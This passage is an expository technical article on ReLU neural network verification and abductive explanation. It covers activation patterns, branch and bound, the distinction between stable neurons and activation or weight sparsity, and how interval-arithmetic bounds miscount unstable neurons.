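# Stable and Sparse Neurons in ReLU Networks, and Whether They Make Exact Explanation Tractable

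## ReLU networks, exact verification and abductive explanation

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden neurons apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each of these neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks classify images and, in one much-studied prototype, advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Since nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading its weights, researchers have built programs that prove properties of its behaviour. Neural network verification aims to prove that a prediction holds for every input in some set, while formal explanation aims to prove that part of an input was enough to determine the prediction.

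Exact verification and abductive explanation are both hard because a ReLU neuron can be on or off, and a proof may have to consider both cases for every neuron. If most neurons stay in one state across all the inputs the proof covers, few cases remain. Verifiers already use this, but it is much less clear whether it also makes provably correct explanations practical to compute for networks of realistic size.

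### Phases and affine pieces

A feed-forward network is arranged in layers of neurons, and each layer takes its inputs only from the layer before. Layer i multiplies those inputs by a weight matrix W<sub>i</sub>, adds a vector of constants b<sub>i</sub> (the biases), and applies ReLU to every entry of the result. The last layer omits ReLU. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

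A neuron's pre-activation is the number that goes into its ReLU. The neuron is in the active phase if its pre-activation is positive and passes through, and in the inactive phase if it outputs zero. An input's activation pattern is the list of the phases of all ReLU neurons on that input.

Fixing the pattern removes everything nonlinear. An active neuron multiplies its pre-activation by 1 and an inactive one by 0, so for a known pattern each layer's ReLU is just a diagonal matrix D<sub>i</sub> of ones and zeros. A network with two hidden layers then computes

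f(x) = W<sub>3</sub> D<sub>2</sub> (W<sub>2</sub> D<sub>1</sub> (W<sub>1</sub> x + b<sub>1</sub>) + b<sub>2</sub>) + b<sub>3</sub>,

which multiplies out to Ax + c for one matrix A and one vector c. That is an affine function: a linear map plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern also form a simple shape, because each phase amounts to one linear inequality on x. The whole network is a patchwork of affine pieces with flat borders.

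Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use an example small enough to take apart by hand. Its inputs are x<sub>1</sub>, between −1 and 1, and x<sub>2</sub>, between 0 and 1. Neuron n<sub>1</sub> has pre-activation 2x<sub>1</sub>, neuron n<sub>2</sub> has x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, and the output is −ReLU(2x<sub>1</sub>) + ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>). Two neurons allow four patterns:

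| n<sub>1</sub> | n<sub>2</sub> | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 < x<sub>1</sub> ≤ x<sub>2</sub> | −2x<sub>1</sub> |
| active | active | x<sub>1</sub> > x<sub>2</sub> | −x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> |
| inactive | active | none | – |

The last pattern never occurs, because it would require both x<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0 and x<sub>1</sub> > x<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0. In general, N neurons allow up to 2<sup>N</sup> patterns, and how many of them a given set of inputs produces is an empirical question.

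### What a verifier has to decide

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output. The most common property is local robustness, which means that the prediction stays the same for every input within a perturbation radius ε of a given input. For images, "within ε" usually means that no pixel changes by more than ε. Verifiers search the region for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. The property holds if no counterexample exists.

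Searching for a counterexample is easy within one activation pattern. Suppose the toy network's output must stay above −0.5. On the piece where the output is −2x<sub>1</sub>, a counterexample is any point with x<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0.25 and x<sub>1</sub> ≤ x<sub>2</sub>. For example, (0.3, 0.7) gives an output of −0.6. Finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. But each activation pattern has its own list, and there can be far too many patterns to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified 45 prototype networks for the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. Each has only 300 ReLU neurons, which allows about 10<sup>90</sup> patterns.

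Deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a given output value is NP-complete, which means that a solution is quick to check but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time on every instance. Katz and colleagues argued this by turning 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables, and a solution makes at least one of the three true in every clause. In the network, each variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1. If q<sub>1</sub>, q<sub>2</sub> and q<sub>3</sub> are the values that enter a clause, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub> − q<sub>3</sub>) equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if none is. The sum of these results over all n clauses can reach n exactly when the formula has a solution. A program that could always decide quickly whether an output value is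 reachable would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Network inputs are continuous, and the device that Katz and colleagues used to force them close to 0 or 1 also allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also changed the proof that solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Their version guesses a phase, active or inactive, for every ReLU neuron and then solves a linear program for the rest. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant. Simplifying the network in other ways helps little, since they proved that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete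 Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), identifies the number of ReLU nodes as the parameter that drives the hardness.

Stable neurons could, in theory, make exact verification and explanation tractable because they reduce the number of cases to check. A neuron that stays in one phase on every input in the region acts there as either the identity or the constant zero, so it doesn't need to be split into cases. If k neurons are unstable, at most 2<sup>k</sup> linear programs are needed to decide the query. This bound can still be very large when almost all neurons are stable. Twenty unstable neurons give up to about a million cases. A network of 100,000 neurons that is 99.9 per cent stable still has a hundred unstable ones, which give up to about 10<sup>30</sup> cases.

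### Branch and bound

The worst case is not the typical case, and verifiers do not list patterns one by one. Most use branch and bound, which makes case distinctions only where it needs them:

1. The verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation over the region. If both have the same sign, the phase is settled. If l < 0 < u, the verifier replaces the ReLU by a relaxation, a pair of straight lines that enclose it.
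2. It carries these lines forward to the output. For robustness, it wants a lower bound on the margin by which the predicted class's score exceeds every other score. A positive bound proves the property.
3. If the bound does not decide the question, the verifier tries to find a counterexample. One is enough to end the whole search.
4. Otherwise it makes a case split: it picks an unsettled neuron, assumes it active in one subproblem and inactive in the other, and returns to the first step with each.

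*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the relaxation in its usual form. The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line is αz, where the verifier can use any α between 0 and 1. The space between the lines is the error the relaxation introduces.

Suppose we want to verify that the toy network's output never exceeds 0.6. Over the full region, the pre-activation of n<sub>1</sub> ranges from −2 to 2 and that of n<sub>2</sub> from −2 to 1, so both neurons need a relaxation. The best upper bound from these relaxations is 2/3, which leaves the claim undecided even though the true maximum is 0. We can then split on n<sub>1</sub>. In the inactive half, x<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0, which forces n<sub>2</sub> to be inactive too, so the output is 0. In the active half, n<sub>1</sub> contributes exactly −2x<sub>1</sub>,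 the range of n<sub>2</sub> shrinks to between −1 and 1, and the upper bound falls to 0.5. Both halves stay below 0.6, so the claim is proved without splitting on n<sub>2</sub>.

The search always ends because no path can split on more neurons than the network has, and once every neuron's phase is fixed, a linear program gives the exact answer. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs and splits on a ReLU only when other repairs fail. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a case of the same branch-and-bound scheme.

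### Exact verifiers and timeouts

A verifier that stops after the second step is incomplete. Its proofs are valid, but it returns "unknown" when the bound doesn't decide the question. An exact verifier, also called a complete verifier, continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) write the possible answers as 1 for proved, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for inconclusive; an exact verifier never returns 0.

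In practice nearly every exact verifier does return 0, because its users set a time limit. In the field's annual competition, each instance consists of a network, a property and a timeout (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bound computation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Any proof that an exact verifier finishes within the time limit is still valid, but the verifier is no longer guaranteed to give an answer, which makes it incomplete, though with a better success rate than other incomplete verifiers.

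A smaller qualification to "exact" is that many verification algorithms assume real-number arithmetic, whereas deployed networks use rounded floating-point numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the border of a property can count as valid or invalid depending on numerical details.

### Abductive explanation

Robustness concerns all the features of an input at once, whereas an explanation singles some of them out. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) proposed selecting these features by abduction, reasoning that looks for hypotheses from which an observation follows. Here the observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are statements of the form "this feature has this value".

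Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, give the definition in its current form. Let κ be the classifier, v the input, c = κ(v) the prediction, and F the set of features. A subset X of F is an abductive explanation if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** For every input x in the feature space, if x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.
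- **Minimality.** No proper subset of X is sufficient.

An explanation is minimal here if none of its features is superfluous. It need not be the smallest possible, since one input can have several minimal explanations of different sizes. Finding a smallest one is harder still, which is why Ignatiev and colleagues treat subset-minimal explanations as the more practical goal.

*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, gives an example that illustrates both conditions and the role of phases. Three features range from 0 to 4. One hidden neuron computes h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(2x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>), another computes h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(−x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>3</sub>), and the network predicts the first class when h<sub>1</sub> − 4h<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0. For the input (1, 1, 3), the difference is 5. If x<sub>1</sub>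 and x<sub>3</sub> are held at 1 and 3 while x<sub>2</sub> varies, the pre-activation of h<sub>2</sub> is x<sub>2</sub> − 4, which is never positive. So h<sub>2</sub> stays inactive, h<sub>1</sub> stays at 5, and the prediction cannot change. The set {1, 3} is therefore sufficient, and the proof needs no case split. The set is also minimal, because holding only x<sub>1</sub> allows the input (1, 4, 0), where the difference is −10, and holding only x<sub>3</sub> allows (0, 4, 3), where it is −1.

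Explanations tend to be large when they must hold for every value of the other features. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore limit the distance from the original input v. In a distance-restricted explanation, sufficiency has to hold only for inputs x that also satisfy ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε in some chosen norm. With the maximum norm, each free feature (each one outside X) may move by at most ε. In their example, a classifier of three real-valued features returns class 1 when 0 < x<sub>1</sub> < 2 and 4x<sub>1</sub> ≥ x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>. For the input (1, 1, 1), the unrestricted explanation contains all three features, but the first feature alone is enough if the changes may add up to no more than 1. A distance-restricted explanation is a weaker claim, because it does not cover inputs farther than ε from v. If ε is so small that no change within it alters the prediction, the explanation is the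 empty set.

The distance bound makes each test of sufficiency an ordinary robustness query, with some features fixed and the rest free. Minimality requires the opposite answer, a counterexample, when any single feature in X is also freed. A timeout can therefore compromise minimality but not sufficiency. In an example from De Palma and colleagues, a tumour classifier has nine features, and the verifier finds a counterexample for one and times out on two others. All three enter the explanation, which remains sufficient, but the two undecided features may be unnecessary.

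Better-known methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradient-based attribution estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and they need far less computation than exact abductive explanation. They carry no guarantee, so a prediction can change even when every feature they rank highly stays the same.

### The argument under test

The case for stable neurons as a route to affordable explanations has five premises, and it needs all of them.

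1. **Most neurons are stable.** Over the regions that verification queries concern, the great majority of neurons in a trained network keep one phase.
2. **A verifier can prove their stability cheaply.** A stable neuron saves nothing if the computed bounds are too loose to show that it is stable, or if tight enough bounds cost as much as the case splits they avoid.
3. **Fewer unstable neurons mean less work.** The bound of 2<sup>k</sup> cases is a ceiling, and the time a verifier really takes could depend on other things, such as which neurons remain and how close the property is to failing.
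4. **Explanation inherits the saving.** One explanation takes many queries, each with its own set of free features, and neurons that are stable in one query need not be stable in the next.
5. **All this survives scale.** The evidence has to hold beyond networks with a few hundred neurons, where exact methods already work, in the large models for which people most want explanations.

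## What it means for a neuron to be stable, and how that differs from sparsity

A ReLU neuron is stable on a region if it has the same phase on every input in that region. If its phase differs on even one input, however unusual, the neuron is unstable there. A neuron can therefore be stable around one image and unstable around another, so calling it stable only makes sense for a specified region.

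Take a network with three features between 0 and 1 and three hidden neurons, whose pre-activations are

a = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 0.5,
b = x<sub>3</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>,
c = x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>3</sub> − 0.25.

The network outputs y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) − ReLU(c) − 0.2 and predicts the positive class if y is above 0. On the input (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), a is 0.8, b is −0.6 and c is 0.05, so y is 0.55 and the prediction is positive.

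Now let each feature move by at most 0.1. Then a lies in [0.6, 1.0], b in [−0.8, −0.4] and c in [−0.15, 0.25]. Throughout this box, a is active and b is inactive, so only c is unstable. A proof that the prediction holds needs two cases instead of eight. If c is inactive, y equals x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 0.7, which is at least 0.4 in the box. If c is active, y equals x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> − 0.45, which is at least 0.35. Over all inputs in [0, 1], however, each pre-activation takes both signs, so no neuron is stable.

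If each feature can move by up to ε from an input v, the pre-activation z of a neuron in the first hidden layer with weights w<sub>j</sub> ranges over z(v) ± ε Σ|w<sub>j</sub>|. The neuron is therefore stable exactly when |z(v)| is at least ε Σ|w<sub>j</sub>|. Here each neuron has two weights of size 1, so a is stable up to a radius of 0.4, b up to 0.3 and c only up to 0.025. In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs depend on one another, which makes its exact range much harder to find.

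A neuron whose pre-activation touches zero without crossing it counts as stable, because both pieces of the ReLU output 0 there. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, accordingly call a neuron activated on an input space if its pre-activation is at least 0 for every input in that space, and deactivated if it is at most 0 for every input.

### Stable and certified stable

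Researchers use "stable" both for what a neuron does and for what a verifier can show about it. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, first define stability by the values the pre-activation actually takes on the region. Those are hard to compute, so they then require that the computed lower and upper bounds have the same sign. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) starts from the computed interval and calls a neuron stable if the verifier's relaxation is exact on it, which for ReLU means that the interval does not cross zero.

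A neuron is certified stable if its computed bounds prove it stable. Valid bounds never certify an unstable neuron, but loose ones can fail to certify a stable one. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the first bounds on one neuron are −0.16 and 0.9, which would call for a case split. Linear programming then raises the lower bound to 0, which shows that the neuron was stable all along and makes the split unnecessary.

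A neuron that is stable on a region is also stable on every part of it. Duong and colleagues build their verifier, VeriStable, on this fact. Each case split restricts the search to a smaller set of inputs, where more neurons may be stable, so VeriStable checks for newly stable neurons after each split.

A neuron that is stable on each of two regions may be unstable on their union. Neuron b is always inactive within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) and always active, with values from 0.4 to 0.8, within 0.1 of (0.2, 0.5, 0.8). It is therefore stable on each box but unstable on the two together. A network could likewise have mostly stable neurons around every image in a dataset but no neuron that is stable over the whole dataset.

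### Activation sparsity

Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that output zero on a single input, usually averaged over a dataset. Duong and colleagues say ReLU networks are popular partly because they tend to be sparsely activated. The high sparsity figures for large language models also refer to activation sparsity.

In the three-neuron network, the input (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) makes one of the three neurons output zero. At (0.8, 0.4, 0.3), which lies in the same box, c also outputs zero, which doubles the sparsity. The stable neurons on the box are still a and b, and a never outputs zero.

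A stably inactive neuron outputs zero on every input in the region, so the share of such neurons can't exceed the activation sparsity of any input there. But high sparsity doesn't guarantee that any neuron is stably inactive. Suppose twenty features are the shares of twenty ingredients in a mixture, so that they are non-negative and add up to 1, and each ingredient i has a neuron with the pre-activation x<sub>i</sub> − 0.5. At most one ingredient can make up more than half of the mixture, so at least nineteen of the twenty neurons output zero on any input, and activation sparsity never falls below 95 per cent. Yet every neuron is unstable, because neuron i is active when ingredient i makes up 60 per cent of the mixture and inactive when all shares are equal.

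Sparsity like this still rules out many activation patterns. Only 21 can occur in the mixture network, because at most one of its 20 neurons is active at a time. But a verifier has to derive that from the constraints linking the neurons, because each neuron's range, taken alone, crosses zero. Once it assumes one neuron is active, the other nineteen become stable, which is the effect VeriStable uses. In a larger network the sparsity limit helps much less. If at most 50 of 1,000 neurons can be active at once, about 10<sup>85</sup> patterns remain possible.

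The opposite extreme is a network in which no neuron ever outputs zero and every neuron is stable. Xiao and colleagues use one to illustrate a method for computing bounds. Its single input z lies between 0 and 1, and its two hidden neurons have pre-activations z + 2 and −z + 2. Both pre-activations are always at least 1, so both neurons act as the identity and activation sparsity is zero on every input. The network needs no case split, and its output, the sum of the two neurons, is always 4.

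### Weight sparsity

Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are zero, and it doesn't depend on the input. In the three-neuron network, each hidden neuron has zero weight on one of the three features, so three of the nine input weights are zero. That share stays the same when the region grows from the small box to all inputs, while the number of stable neurons falls from two to none. In the mixture network, each neuron has a nonzero weight on only one of twenty features, so 95 per cent of the input weights are zero, but again no neuron is stable.

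Weight sparsity and stability are easy to confuse because both speed up verification and some training methods increase both. Zero weights reduce the number of variables in the linear programs that a verifier solves, whereas stable neurons reduce the number of case splits. Xiao and colleagues treat sparsity and stability as separate properties, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) keeps that distinction.

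Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, show that stability and weight sparsity can change separately. They first added ℓ<sub>1</sub>-regularisation, a training penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. For a perturbation radius of 0.1, the average number of unstable neurons fell from 1,517.9 to 505.3, although they verified the network without the penalty on only 100 images. The drop may be because smaller weights narrow the range of a pre-activation, as the range formula shows for first-layer neurons, so it is less likely to cross zero. They then set all weights smaller than 0.001 to zero. This barely changed the average number of unstable neurons, from 505.3 to 502.7, but cut the average solving time from 22.0 to 11.7 seconds.

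The size of a weight is also a poor guide to whether it matters, because even a large weight into a neuron that never turns on has no effect. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, removed stably inactive neurons and their connections, which doesn't change the output for any valid input. They then checked when ordinary pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first, would have removed the same connections. It would have removed some of them only at the 99th percentile, after nearly all the other connections.

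### What a dataset can show

Running a network on a dataset and recording each neuron's phase takes little compute. This can prove a neuron unstable, by finding one input on which it is active and another on which it is inactive, but it can't prove a neuron stable on a region with infinitely many points, however many inputs are tested.

Serra and colleagues measured how often neurons that appear stable on training images change phase on test images. Their algorithm uses the training images to rule out unstable neurons before a computationally demanding search for proof that the others are stable. In one experiment, they skipped this search and treated every neuron that kept one phase on all training images as stable. These made up an average of 31.93 per cent of neurons in their MNIST classifiers, and 40.86 and 41.98 per cent in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small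 colour photographs. On the test images, 1.16, 0.60 and 1.19 per cent of these neurons, respectively, changed phase.

An error rate of about 1 per cent may well be acceptable to someone who wants a smaller network, but it means the list can't serve as a proof. The rate is also only a lower bound, because the test images are another finite sample of the same kind of input, and an adversary trying to flip a neuron can use an input that doesn't resemble them.

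A neuron that is only rarely in one phase is even further from being stable. Suppose that x<sub>3</sub> exceeds x<sub>1</sub> in only 5 per cent of the training inputs for the three-neuron network. Neuron b is then active on only those inputs, so on average it contributes heavily to activation sparsity. But it is unstable on any region that includes those inputs and some of the others, because it is active on the former and inactive on the latter.

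### Pruning a neuron and removing one exactly

Xiao and colleagues nevertheless act on such frequencies, in a step called ReLU pruning. If a neuron is active on less than 10 per cent of the training images, they replace it with the constant zero. If it is inactive on less than 10 per cent, they replace its ReLU with the identity. Either way, the verifier no longer has to split on it. With this step, the average number of unstable neurons on MNIST fell from 502.7 to 278.2, and test accuracy fell from 98.99 to 98.94 per cent. That is a net loss of five images in 10,000, though more predictions may have changed, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out.

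Applying the rule to neuron b in the example above deletes ReLU(b) from the output. On the input (0.3, 0.5, 0.8), a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is −0.55. The original network computes 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.4 and predicts the negative class. The pruned network computes 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and predicts the positive class. Because the two networks can classify the same input differently, a proof about the pruned network does not establish the same result for the original.

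This is not a problem for Xiao and colleagues' purpose, because they prune the network before they verify it. Their proofs are sound for the pruned network, and anyone who deploys that network gets the guarantee. But if someone wants to explain a decision that the original network has already made, an explanation that is exact for the pruned network might be wrong for the original, particularly on unusual inputs where the pruned neuron would have changed phase.

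Removing the nonlinearity of a certified stable neuron leaves the network's output unchanged for every input in the region. Zhong and colleagues prove this for the reduced networks they build before verification. A stably inactive neuron always outputs zero, so it can be deleted. A stably active neuron passes on its pre-activation unchanged, so its weights can be merged with those of the next layer. In their worked example, on inputs between −1 and 1, a layer of five neurons has one that is stably inactive, three that are stably active and one that is unstable. The three active neurons feed two outputs, so two new neurons can replace them. To keep the usual layered format, the method gives the new neurons a ReLU too. Where necessary, it raises a bias to keep them active and subtracts the same amount afterwards.

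On the box within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), the same treatment turns the three-neuron network into

y = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 0.7 − ReLU(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>3</sub> − 0.25).

The simplified formula has one ReLU left and gives the same output as the original network at every point of the box. Outside the box, the outputs can differ. At (0.3, 0.5, 0.8), the formula gives 0.1 and the original network gives −0.4, which is the same error that pruning by frequency caused. Both methods delete ReLU(b), but the exact method can do so only for queries about a region where b is certified inactive, and it has to start again from the original network when the region changes.

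### Which region

Whether a neuron is stable therefore depends on the region chosen. The ranges below are for the three-neuron network, and each fixed feature keeps its value from (0.8, 0.5, 0.2).

| Region | Range of a | Range of b | Range of c | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features within 0.1 | 0.6 to 1.0 | −0.8 to −0.4 | −0.15 to 0.25 | c |
| Only x<sub>1</sub> free, from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.8 to 0.2 | 0.05 | b |
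| Only x<sub>2</sub> free, from 0 to 1 | 0.3 to 1.3 | −0.6 | −0.45 to 0.55 | c |
| Only x<sub>3</sub> free, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 to 0.2 | −0.75 to 0.25 | b, c |
| All features from 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −1 to 1 | −1.25 to 0.75 | a, b, c |

Robustness verification usually considers a small box round an input. Such a box is easy to write down, and a small enough radius makes every neuron stable unless its pre-activation is exactly zero at the centre. But a claim about such a small box covers very little. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that the boxes for which verification succeeds are too tight to include the images in a test set. A proof about such a box applies to slightly altered copies of one image, but usually not to another image of the same digit.

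A box in a few features fixes most of the input and lets the remaining features vary, perhaps over their whole range. Queries for abductive explanations have this form. Neither this region nor the small box contains the other, so a count of stable neurons for one doesn't apply to the other. The count depends on which features are free, as well as how many. In the table, freeing x<sub>3</sub> makes two neurons unstable, while freeing either x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub> makes one unstable.

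The whole input domain is the most demanding of these regions. A neuron that is stable there is stable for every query, so one certificate covers them all. For MNIST, Serra and colleagues take the domain to be every assignment of values between 0 and 1 to the 784 pixels. Nearly all of these images look like noise, and a single one is enough to make a neuron unstable. They could remove almost nothing from the networks they trained without regularisation if the outputs had to stay exactly the same. They also tried to exclude some of the noise by requiring the pixel values to add up to between 15 and 320, the range observed in the data, rather than the 0 to 784 that the full domain allows. This sped up the search for stable neurons in 69.6 per cent of the cases that finished within the time limit, though the constraint still admits many images that look nothing like handwritten digits.

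People would presumably like to prove things about the set of all natural inputs, such as every image of a digit that someone might write. More neurons may well be stable on this set than on the whole domain, since the domain contains it, but a verifier needs a region in mathematical form. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that in most cases no precise definition of this set exists, and that the common substitute is a union of small regions around the training inputs. Datasets have thousands to hundreds of millions of items, so even writing that union into a specification is infeasible. The union would also leave out the natural inputs that fall between the regions, and a neuron that is stable in each region could still be unstable across them.

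Another option is to define the region by the neurons themselves, fixing a phase for each of several chosen neurons and taking all inputs that produce those phases. Such a region can be large and irregular, and it is easy to check whether an input belongs to it by running the network. On MNIST, Geng and colleagues verified regions of this kind that together contained 84 per cent of the data. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the coverage of the two approaches on ACAS Xu, for the inputs in one head-on encounter that call for the advisory "weak left". Boxes around three reference points covered 4.23 per cent of these inputs. A pattern learnt from all the inputs with that advisory covered 26.36 per cent, and removing the neurons that the proof did not need raised this to 32.43 per cent.

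When a region is defined by fixing the states of chosen neurons, those neurons are stable on it by construction, so their stability is part of the claim and not a discovery about the network. Fixing more neurons makes the proof easier but the region smaller. A fixed pattern also does not guarantee the right prediction. With a active and b inactive, the three-neuron network's output is positive on (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) and negative on (0.3, 0.3, 0.1). The region's borders depend on the network's weights, so a reader can test whether the claim covers a given input but has no simple description of all the inputs it covers.

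## Proving that a neuron is stable

A verifier can skip the case split on a stable neuron only if it has a proof that the neuron is stable. Many exact verifiers write the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU y = max(0, z) whose pre-activation z lies between l and u, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use four inequalities and a variable p that must be 0 or 1:

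y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·p, y ≤ z − l(1 − p).

Setting p = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting p = 1 forces y to equal z, so trying both values of p is a case split. If u ≤ 0, the equation y = 0 replaces these constraints, and if l ≥ 0, the equation y = z replaces them, so p disappears in both cases. But if the neuron is stable and the computed l and u still have opposite signs, p stays in the program and the solver may branch on it. The second premise therefore depends on how tight the bounds are and how much computation they take.

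### Why there is no cheap exact test

Zhong and colleagues show that deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard. They start from a problem already known to be hard, which is deciding whether a network's single output can fall below zero on a given region. Applying a ReLU to that output makes it the pre-activation of a new neuron. If one test input gives a positive value, the new neuron is stable exactly when no input in the region gives a negative one. A fast test for stability would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

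When the features vary independently, the range formula from the previous section is exact for the first hidden layer. From the second layer on, an exact test of one neuron is itself a verification query about all the layers before it. Verifiers therefore compute bounds that are valid but may be too wide, and the methods differ in how tight their bounds are and how much computation they need.

### Interval arithmetic

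The cheapest method in common use, interval arithmetic, computes each layer's bounds from those of the previous layer alone. Split the weight matrix W into W<sup>+</sup>, which keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W<sup>−</sup>, which keeps the negative ones. If the previous layer's outputs lie between l and u, then the pre-activations z satisfy

W<sup>+</sup>l + W<sup>−</sup>u + b ≤ z ≤ W<sup>+</sup>u + W<sup>−</sup>l + b.

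The calculation of the lower bound multiplies each positive weight by the lowest value of its input and each negative weight by the highest. ReLU then raises any negative bound to zero, and the calculation repeats for the next layer. The method needs only a few matrix multiplications.

This method is weak because it lets every neuron take its worst value at once, even when no input makes that happen. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a network from the previous section, in which the input z lies between 0 and 1 and two neurons compute z + 2 and −z + 2. The first neuron ranges from 2 to 3 and the second from 1 to 2, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5, but the sum is always 4. To reach 3, z would have to be 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second.

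An error of this size can make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts 4.5 from the sum. Its pre-activation is always −0.5, so it is stably inactive, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1.5 to 0.5.

Xiao and colleagues also describe an improved version that replaces each always-active neuron with its formula in terms of the previous layer. Here that gives (z + 2) + (−z + 2), where z cancels to leave 4. Neurons not proven to be always active keep their intervals. For a network with d layers, the improvement takes on the order of d<sup>2</sup> extra matrix multiplications and more memory.

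### How many neurons intervals miscount

To measure the effect, Xiao and colleagues counted unstable neurons in MNIST classifiers with two convolutional layers, in which each neuron sees only a patch of the layer before, and a third layer of 100 fully connected neurons. For each perturbation radius they had a control network and a second one that they had trained to have more stable neurons. In the first layer all methods agree. In the second, naive intervals overcount by at most 1.7 per cent and improved intervals by at most 0.4 per cent. The third layer is much worse:

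| Network | Unstable in layer 3, verifier's bounds | Improved intervals | Naive intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, control | 31.7 | 43.4 (+36.8%) | 70.0 (+120.5%) |
| ε = 0.1, trained for stability | 14.7 | 19.0 (+29.4%) | 33.5 (+128.5%) |
| ε = 0.2, control | 37.9 | 48.9 (+28.9%) | 69.8 (+84.0%) |
| ε = 0.2, trained for stability | 24.1 | 28.4 (+18.1%) | 40.5 (+68.3%) |
| ε = 0.3, control | 40.7 | 46.0 (+12.9%) | 48.3 (+18.5%) |
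| ε = 0.3, trained for stability | 28.6 | 31.2 (+8.9%) | 32.1 (+12.2%) |

Xiao and colleagues summarise this as an overcount of less than 36.8 per cent for improved intervals, compared with 128.5 per cent for naive ones. These are each method's worst results, and they come from different networks. On the control network for ε = 0.1, the overcount is 36.8 per cent for improved intervals and 120.5 per cent for naive ones.

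The verifier computed the baseline they call "exact" with linear programming, which can also classify a stable neuron as unstable, so the true overcounts could be larger. However, the third layer is only a small part of the control network. Over all three layers, the baseline has about 278 unstable neurons. Improved intervals give 290.5, and naive intervals give about 320, which is an overcount of 15 per cent.

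### Why the error grows with depth

Subtracting the lower bound from the upper one shows where the error comes from. The width of a neuron's interval is

Σ |w<sub>j</sub>| (u<sub>j</sub> − l<sub>j</sub>),

where j runs over the neuron's inputs. Only the sizes of the weights appear in this formula. Their signs have dropped out, so contributions that would cancel in the real network add up instead. In the example, two inputs of width 1 give a sum of width 2 when the true width is 0. The next layer multiplies this inflated width by its own weights and adds up again. ReLU removes the negative part of each interval, but it does nothing to restore the lost cancellation.

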